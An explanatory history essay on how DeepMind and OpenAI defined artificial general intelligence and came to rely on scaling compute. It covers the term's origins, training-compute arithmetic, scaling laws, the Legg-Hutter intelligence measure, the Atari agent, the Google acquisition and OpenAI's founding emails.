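# How AI labs framed the goal of artificial general intelligence, and how scaling became their dominant strategy

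## What AGI, compute and scaling mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Building one was the stated aim of both DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. Both expected to get there mainly through talented people and new ideas. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that massive computer clusters "play a less important role" than ideas. The labs still called their goal AGI a decade later, but they had come to think they were short of computing power rather than ideas. By 2026, AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,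 2026), an expert review that governments commissioned.

### A goal without an agreed test

The phrase is older than either lab. Hardly anyone noticed when Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off a new arms race. His definition covered systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*).

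Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", unaware of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less. "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built a champion chess program. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

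What the editors wanted was a way to mark their subject off from narrow AI, meaning programs that do one thing. The new name managed that. It didn't settle much else, as Goertzel admits: no real system is good at everything, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. (Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected more than 70 definitions.)

Two decades later, tests for AGI still differ so much that they give opposite verdicts on the same generation of machines. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI might start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that the company needn't stay that valuable. Days earlier, Kahn reports, Google DeepMind researchers including Legg had proposed a far stricter test, in which a machine should at least match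 the median adult in all of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. They judged that the models of the time were ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall but well behind in learning from experience.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines it as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, and takes into account the data and energy it needs to adapt. These definitions don't describe superintelligence, the usual word for a machine far beyond any person, though public discussion often confuses it with AGI.

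A company can pursue AGI without defining it, because it can choose a direction without specifying an end point. Legg put the term on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan, where it showed investors and recruits that the company would not be building narrow products. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that the mission would be "to create the first general AI". He did not define general AI in the email, which is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He went straight on to the size of the team, a spare building, the governance board and pay, all of which could be decided without a test for AGI.

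When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models up to, but not including, AGI. The contract therefore required someone to decide what counted as AGI. At first, according to press reports at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board would make that decision. Kahn, citing reporting by *The Information*, writes that the 2023 contract defined AGI as a technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is a strange measure of intelligence, because a machine could match people at everything and still fail the test if its owner sold it too cheaply.

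Kahn also reports a less charitable explanation for the term's popularity: a vague milestone makes it easy to announce progress. That may well be true of some announcements, but it doesn't explain why Legg and Goertzel liked the phrase when there was almost nothing to sell.

### How training turns compute into a model

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit combines the signals it receives from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection has a strength, called a weight, which starts out random. Weights make up nearly all of the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

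To train a language model, developers cut a huge body of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives text such as "Jefferson was President after" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the network gave that token a low probability. It then works backwards through the layers, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, without anyone writing in rules about presidents or other subjects.

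*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's 2020 essay on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes the order in which a language model learns, using the example of a model that predicts one character at a time. Pure guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character, and matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5. The model next learns spelling and punctuation, then which words tend to appear together. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and after that each further tenth of a bit is harder to remove than the last.

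This first and usually largest stage is *pretraining*. Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, partly through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning that suits games, a system improves by competing against copies of itself. *Inference compute* is the computation a finished model uses to produce answers, and recent systems use a good deal of it on intermediate steps before they reply. A *frontier lab* is an organisation that trains the most capable general models of its time.

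*Compute* is the amount of calculation that all this takes, and loosely also the hardware that supplies it. The unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training budgets are totals.) For pretraining a language model there is a handy estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

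The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, because the program has to work out how the loss depends on the signals between layers as well as on the weights.

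Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens requires 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, six times the parameter count times the number of tokens. A machine sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about 33 hours. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Gwern gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. This is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the small model. Dividing it by six times GPT-3's parameter count shows that OpenAI must have trained the model on about 300 billion tokens.

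The estimate applies to networks that use all their parameters on every token. For networks that use only some of them, the calculation should count only the parameters in use. The estimate leaves out failed runs, small experiments, later refinement and inference, so it understates the total compute a lab uses on a model. It also doesn't show how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens would require the same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP as the one above, and experiments would be needed to determine which is better.

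### Law, hypothesis and strategy

People who say "scaling works" may mean any of three things, and people arguing about AI often present evidence for one as proof of another.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. Gwern uses one that OpenAI's researchers fitted to their language models:

**loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)**

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3 this gives 1.73, which leaves the model about as unsure as someone choosing between five or six equally likely tokens. For a run the size of the small example it gives roughly 2.5, or twelve equally likely tokens. The exponent is tiny, so the returns are steady and expensive. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. Another thousandfold beyond GPT-3 would bring it to 1.24, and halving it at that rate would take nearly two million times the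 compute.

The formula summarizes past training runs and might not hold for larger ones. Even where it holds, it predicts only a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and not what the model will be able to do. Gwern, who is as keen on scaling as anyone, writes that he doesn't know what a future model would learn from the next drop in loss, and that as far as he can tell nobody else does either.

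The *scaling hypothesis* goes much further, claiming that general intelligence will emerge from simple learning methods given enough parameters, data and compute. Gwern argues for it from the falling error curve by looking at the errors that remain once a model has learned the easy things. People predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character. A good model's error is only slightly higher, but the difference includes hard cases, such as whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Getting the pronouns right throughout a text may reduce the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this argument, a model has to reason to remove the last of its error, because nothing simpler will remove it.

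The argument for the scaling hypothesis is clever, and Gwern says that for years it struck him as a bit of a magic trick. He says it could fail if there isn't enough text in the world to teach the subtle things, if the network keeps learning surface facts without learning to reason, or if the design has a limit that no amount of compute can overcome. GPT-3 persuaded him because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. That is real evidence that scale improves more than text prediction, but it is still some way from general intelligence. The evidence people want for the hypothesis also depends on how they define AGI, since someone who requires learning from experience will look for different evidence from someone who requires economic value.

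A *scaling strategy* is a lab's decision to put most of its added resources into larger training runs. Whether that is wise depends on prices and on what else the money could buy, as well as on how AI works. Bennett accepts that adding compute, data and parameters has produced the progress of recent years, and even that scaling will eventually lead to AGI, but he says "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He argues that large models need too much energy, and so many examples that they cope badly with anything rare or new. He would rather put the effort into other principles and hybrid designs. He can therefore accept the scaling law, and something close to the scaling hypothesis, and still think the strategy is a poor one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the bet itself, an objection that doesn't require disputing the measured effects of scale. In a talk at the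 Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he called the premise that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet".

A lab could also spend heavily on hardware without believing that size alone would be enough. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas necessary for building AGI", and in the same email asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that researchers with fast enough machines would find the missing ideas. Gwern attributes a similar view, which he calls the weak scaling hypothesis, to the DeepMind of 2020. On this view, researchers have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, using compute to help find them, and can then scale up each piece. Gwern was an outsider inferring this from what DeepMind published and built.

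### Rivalry and the compute race

The labs were competing before any of them tried to win by outspending the others on hardware. In his first email to Musk on the subject, in May 2015, Altman suggested that "someone other than Google" should build AGI first. At that time the labs competed for researchers. On the day OpenAI launched that December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk warned that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people anywhere.

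A *compute race* is a narrower kind of race, in which labs raise their spending on compute because their rivals do. This makes sense only if extra hardware gives a lab an advantage that cleverness can't easily make up, and Sutskever thought this had only just become true. In June 2017 he told Musk that a big cluster used to let a lab run more experiments at once, which helped so little that a university group could still compete with Google. He estimated that once engineers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive grew ten to a hundredfold.

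A rising hardware budget doesn't prove that a lab is racing its competitors. A lab may buy more chips because its last model improved with more compute, and it would do the same if it had no competitors. Sutskever expressed both motives in a July 2017 email. He expected better results each year as hardware improved, but he also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and he valued one chip project for putting OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. Only the second motive is about competition, and you couldn't tell from the total spent which of the two had moved him.

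## DeepMind, 2010 to 2014: AGI as a scientific research programme

Five years before OpenAI was founded, few researchers would say in public that they were trying to build AGI. Shane Legg told a reader in the comments on his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Legg was then working on neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis.

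Hassabis himself hesitated over the term AGI when he spoke in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected AI to improve itself rapidly beyond human ability. He said "different approaches to building", stalled, and then said "AGI", according to the journalist Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, since Hassabis's real aim was a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. The plan worked, and Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind went on to raise.

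### Two talks at the Singularity Summit

Hassabis discussed how to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how the brain's larger circuits work. He said researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some wrote out the rules of thought by hand, but he believed the mind was too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to prising open a computer and studying its transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He wanted to learn the brain's algorithms, its methods for turning sensory information into knowledge, and write software that used them.

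In an interview two days before the talk (*A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, Kurzweil Library, 2010), he said that copying whole brains was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. He also said that machine learning had no good way to get from an image to an abstract idea, such as what a city is, and he hoped neuroscience would fill that gap.

Legg spoke about universal measures of intelligence. The next year, in a paper published under DeepMind's name, he explained why he wanted one. Legg and Veness (2011) wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure their progress.

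### A measure of intelligence without compute

The measure came from Legg's earlier work with Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled the 70-odd definitions they had collected into one of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

Their example of an environment is a game in which someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The player is the agent and its guesses are its actions. After each toss it receives an observation, which is how the coins landed, and a reward if it guessed right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any task fits this scheme, from chess to writing a novel, because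 the environment can hand out rewards for anything. The intelligence of an agent is then

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E**

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
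- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's universal intelligence.

If three environments each need a 10-bit program (real tasks need far longer ones), each has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that collects all the reward in one and none in the others scores 1/1,024. An agent that collects half the reward in all three scores 3/2,048, which makes it one and a half times as intelligent by this measure, even though the specialist collects twice as much reward in its own environment. In this sense, the formula equates intelligence with generality. Legg and Hutter contrast Garry Kasparov, who would still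 play well if someone changed the rules of chess, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

The weights are contentious. An average over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally, so Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor. A sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness had already noticed a related problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a language that handles lists concisely gives more weight to environments made of lists. The measure would reflect success in the real world only if the language resembled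 the real world.

The formula does not include compute. Legg and Hutter write that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one runs on a phone and the other fills a data centre. An agent may lose reward by wasting attempts, but there is no limit on how long it can calculate between them. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run. Bennett's definition of AGI differs from this one by taking account of the data and energy a system needs.

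The definition of the goal left out the compute needed to reach it, but that doesn't imply that DeepMind's founders thought compute didn't matter. Legg and Veness had to limit compute as soon as they tried to use the measure. No program can calculate K, so they generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, treated each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Some random programs never finish, so they threw out any that ran past 1,000 steps in a cycle, which left about 90% of them. They looked forward to raising the limit when hardware improved.

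### Solving intelligence with brains and games

Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010, and the company moved into an attic on Russell Square in London. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis meant the second half fairly literally, telling the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master subjects including cancer, climate change and macroeconomics.

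Hassabis also described DeepMind as an Apollo programme for AI. In the talk, reported by IBTimes UK (2015), he followed the comparison immediately by saying that DeepMind by then had more than 100 researchers with PhDs. He seems to have been thinking of how Apollo gathered talent around one goal, rather than of its enormous budget.

DeepMind tested its programs on games. Hassabis had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, and had later designed video games and run a studio. A game is isolated from the rest of the world, and a program can play it thousands of times without hurting anyone. Games also fit Legg and Hutter's scheme directly, because the screen provides the observation, the joystick provides the action and the score provides the reward. Legg thought that if a program could learn a really wide range of games from what appears on the screen, and carry understanding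 from one game to another, it would be a sign that human-level AI was close.

Neuroscience was supposed to narrow the search for an AGI design. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He answered that the brain appears to use a form of it, temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction of future reward corrects the one before. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can be part of a working intelligence, though not that a machine must use it. But Legg suspected that neuroscience research on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be of little use to AGI for at least five years, and he expected machine learning researchers to invent a substitute first.

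### The Atari agent

The programme's first famous result was an agent that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how the agent learned each game from only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible moves.

The network takes in the last four frames, which the researchers shrank to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. Two layers slide small filters across the picture to pick out local patterns, and a third layer of 256 units combines the results. The network then outputs a number, called Q, for each move the game allows. Q estimates the total future score if the agent makes that move now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with distant points counting for less than immediate ones. The agent usually makes the move with the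 highest Q. To explore, it chooses every move at random at first, and one move in ten at random after the first million frames.

To train the network, the program compares each estimate with a target:

**target = reward now + γ × highest Q in the next position**

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts future points. If a move earns 1 point, γ is 0.9 and the network predicts a value of 10 for the best following move, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had predicted 7 for the original move, the program adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap. Each target combines the network's own prediction with the points the move actually earned, so over many games the predictions for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves led to.

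Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had sometimes been unstable, partly because consecutive frames look nearly alike and an agent that currently prefers to go left will mostly see what happens on the left. Mnih and colleagues used *experience replay*: they stored the last million frames and trained on small random samples of them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presented this as an idea from neurobiology, because the hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to try replay, but Mnih and colleagues credited a 1993 report on reinforcement learning for robots and justified the technique on statistical grounds.

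The researchers used the same design and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The agent normally processed every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it processed every third, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible at the usual interval. The average scores are below, except that the human figure is an expert's median score after about two hours of play.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's agent | Human expert |
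|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The agent beat the human expert at three games. It did badly at games that require long-term planning, and its Seaquest score was about a sixteenth of the expert's. An evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector also achieved a higher best score in Space Invaders than the agent did. The agent needed far more practice than the expert. It trained on 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

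In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind the bricks. Other games took years longer, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

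The researchers trained a fresh network for each game, so only the learning method was general. Legg and Hutter's formula allows that, since it scores an agent separately in each environment, but Legg had wanted to see transfer between games, and there was none. Hodson points out that if someone had moved the paddle up slightly, the Breakout player would have failed, at least until it had trained for thousands more rounds. He adds that most of life, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score. Both objections seem fair against the claim that the agent was a step towards AGI, though neither undermines the result that one program could learn dozens of games from pixels.

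### How much the hardware mattered

The network was tiny by later standards, and a university group could have afforded to train it. The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give imply about 680,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has roughly 250,000 times as many. Training the *Nature* version took 12 to 14 days per game on a single graphics processor (GPU), according to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). In his 2009 post, Legg put a PC with two high-end graphics cards at around 10¹³ operations a second. At that rate, one card running at full speed for two weeks would perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a fifty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

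Mnih and colleagues saw a role for compute as well as ideas. They started from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had taught itself to play at a superhuman level some 20 years earlier, and wondered what two decades of better hardware, along with newer networks and algorithms, would add to the same approach. Their hardware looks modest in 2026, but it would not have been available to the builders of TD-Gammon.

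More direct evidence comes from after the sale to Google. In July 2015 DeepMind presented Gorila, a version of the Atari agent that spread the same learning method over many computers. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the total as 130 machines. Gorila beat the single-GPU agent on 41 of the 49 games, and on most games it matched the older agent's performance about ten times faster. The researchers had to invent a way to split up the work, but more compute improved the results without any change to the rules by which the agent learned.

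In his December 2009 post, written before DeepMind existed, Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extended the trend to 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He added that more compute would still help, because it speeds up the search for algorithms and lets people use inefficient ones.

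On that basis, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his expected value, and he was 90% sure it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and told an interviewer that the chance of AGI would reach 50% by 2028. The Decoder reports the same year and odds in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

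The post assumes that other people would keep building faster supercomputers and that AGI researchers would benefit. Legg didn't discuss who would pay for an AGI lab to use such a machine, and a company with £2 million could not have bought one. The other half of the forecast was weaker, because a graph of supercomputer speeds can't show when somebody will discover an algorithm. One commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when others with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he had asked who followed both fields gave roughly similar estimates, and he admitted that this was quite likely a biased selection.

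### The sale to Google

Within a few years DeepMind could no longer simply wait for hardware to improve. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page for the book. *Book review*, a LessWrong post, summarises Mallaby's account. By late 2012, it says, Thiel had given up on investing further because DeepMind had become too expensive and, strangely for the time, too mainstream. Hassabis resented the hours he spent raising money. Facebook offered more than Google, but he turned it down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, an early investor, also tried to buy the company.

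Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book reports that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough compute. The reviewer adds that Mallaby says little about why DeepMind rejected Musk, so it's hard to know how firmly the book supports this explanation.

Other accounts explain the sale to Google differently. Hodson writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell, since he had plenty of cash and planned to fund research by making games, although Google's money and computing power were part of the attraction. In 2015 Hassabis stressed that DeepMind's mission matched Google's aim of organising the world's information, but the head of a new subsidiary would be expected to say so in public. Digitopoly's *Book review* finds it hard to imagine any path other than a sale, because only a handful of firms could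 supply the infrastructure. The LessWrong reviewer is less sure, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, with difficulty.

The compute explanation for the sale is probably right but incomplete. Gorila, which appeared a year and a half later, used 130 machines for Atari, and few start-ups could have spared that many. But Mallaby conducted his interviews long after compute had become the industry's obsession, and later events tend to shape how people remember their reasons. Wanting more compute also didn't make Hassabis a believer in scale. He and his colleagues later disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force, and according to the LessWrong reviewer, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

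### One careful team

Hassabis hoped that the best AI researchers would end up in a single group, working in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project, solely on the safe creation of superintelligence. The appeal of this "singleton" plan is that a team with no rivals can stop to check its work.

Legg had argued for nearly the opposite in 2009. He thought that relying on one centrally coordinated team was like betting on one horse and was almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several teams, drop the ones that stalled and focus seriously on safety once one of them made substantial progress. In 2011 he worried that large companies or governments might secretly panic about AI and start an arms race.

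The sale to Google put DeepMind inside a company with shareholders, and the founders tried to limit what the new owner could do. Hodson reports that in the year before the deal both sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology. All three founders were reportedly on the board, but nobody published its members' names. Hodson learned the terms from anonymous sources, one of whom believed the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The agreement would matter only once someone decided that AGI technology existed, a difficulty that OpenAI and Microsoft later built into their own contract.

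An agreement with Google couldn't bind anyone else. DeepMind also held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both heard its plans and then helped launch OpenAI. In the passage the LessWrong reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard to "double-cross him".

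## OpenAI, 2015 to 2016: a nonprofit lab built on talent and openness

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk a short case for a second AGI lab. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google, which had owned DeepMind for over a year, to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Hassabis had the same model in mind, but Altman's project would compete with DeepMind from the start.

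### Someone other than Google

The founders feared that one company or one man would control AGI. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new lab Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits that The Verge published in 2026. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

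Musk later told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once his close friend, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* doubts this, arguing that people like Musk believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else, so he would have found fault with whoever was ahead. That's hard to test, though Musk did repeatedly make the same complaint about Page in private.

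Altman's reasoning also overlooks that, even if nobody can stop AI, a second lab might make its development faster and more rushed. Another commenter blames the founders for this, saying they intensified a race in which DeepMind had had no real competition. The founders were betting that the benefits of a lab with better motives would outweigh the harm from the added competition.

They hoped that making the lab a nonprofit would keep its motives good. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so they could still get rich from other people's start-ups, but not from what they built at the lab. The plan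 dealt with the profit motive better than with the concentration of power, since five people would still make the final decisions about AGI.

Musk wavered about the legal form. On 20 November he wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, because paying people partly in Y Combinator stock and partly from a nonprofit "muddies the alignment of incentives". OpenAI later cited this email as proof that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start. But Field describes another email from the same month in which Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity that would try to earn more than it spent and keep the surplus in reserve. He didn't object in either email that a charity couldn't raise enough money, which became the main argument for changing the structure two years later.

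*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) announced the lab on 11 December. In it, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the lab would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They expected AI eventually to match people at "virtually every intellectual task", which is roughly what AGI means, though they didn't use the term.

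### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The announcement put the commitment at $1 billion and named the funders, including Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Brockman and Sutskever added that they expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

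The donations OpenAI received were also a small fraction of the $1 billion announced. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives Musk's share as $38 million. A later OpenAI post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), gives the total as $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the announced sum. These totals include donations made after 2016, so the lab had less in its first year. By August 2017 Musk was usually donating $5 million a quarter, according to Field, a rate at which giving $1 billion would take 50 years.

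Musk insisted to Brockman that the commitment was real, and perhaps he meant it. Either way, the number was meant to impress people the lab wanted to hire. While editing the opening paragraphs, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Both men's drafts warned that the lab would pay less than others would offer. The published version warned instead that "the work is difficult".

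Salaries were the obvious early expense. The lab started work in January 2016 with what Altman, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), calls "15 nerds sitting around trying to figure out how to make progress". That February, Brockman put founding salaries at $275,000, plus a little Y Combinator stock. At that rate, fifteen people cost about $4 million a year. New recruits were to get $175,000 and a bonus of around $125,000. Competitors could offer much more. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, about $1.25 million a year.

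### Key ideas and urgency

On 19 February 2016, Musk emailed Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to work out "concepts". The problem didn't sound very hard to him, and he suspected that linking many neural networks together was at least a key part of the answer. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%, "given their resources".

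Sutskever replied that morning. Solving concepts would not be enough, he wrote, because several other problems stood between researchers and human-level AI:

- *unsupervised learning*, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled;
- *transfer learning*, in which it uses what it learned on one task to do another;
- *lifetime learning*, in which it goes on learning throughout its existence;
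- language, at which the field was "doing pretty badly".

He expected significant progress on these problems in the coming years. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he said, and he believed powerful ideas came from top people. He considered massive computer clusters helpful and "very worth getting", but less important.

Sutskever was less certain about hardware than this ranking suggests. He allowed that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell". Nobody can work out how much compute the right algorithm needs without knowing the algorithm. He was therefore ranking only the obstacles he could see, which left the order open to revision, and he changed it the next year.

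Apart from the word "resources", which could have meant computers, Musk's message was about people. He wanted to find the best researchers in the world, do whatever it took to hire them, and give the lab "a high sense of urgency". He also wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Three days later he attributed DeepMind's progress to "the talent level over there". Sutskever thought a conventionally significant result was achievable in that time because the people they already had were very good, but that a result that changed the field would take longer.

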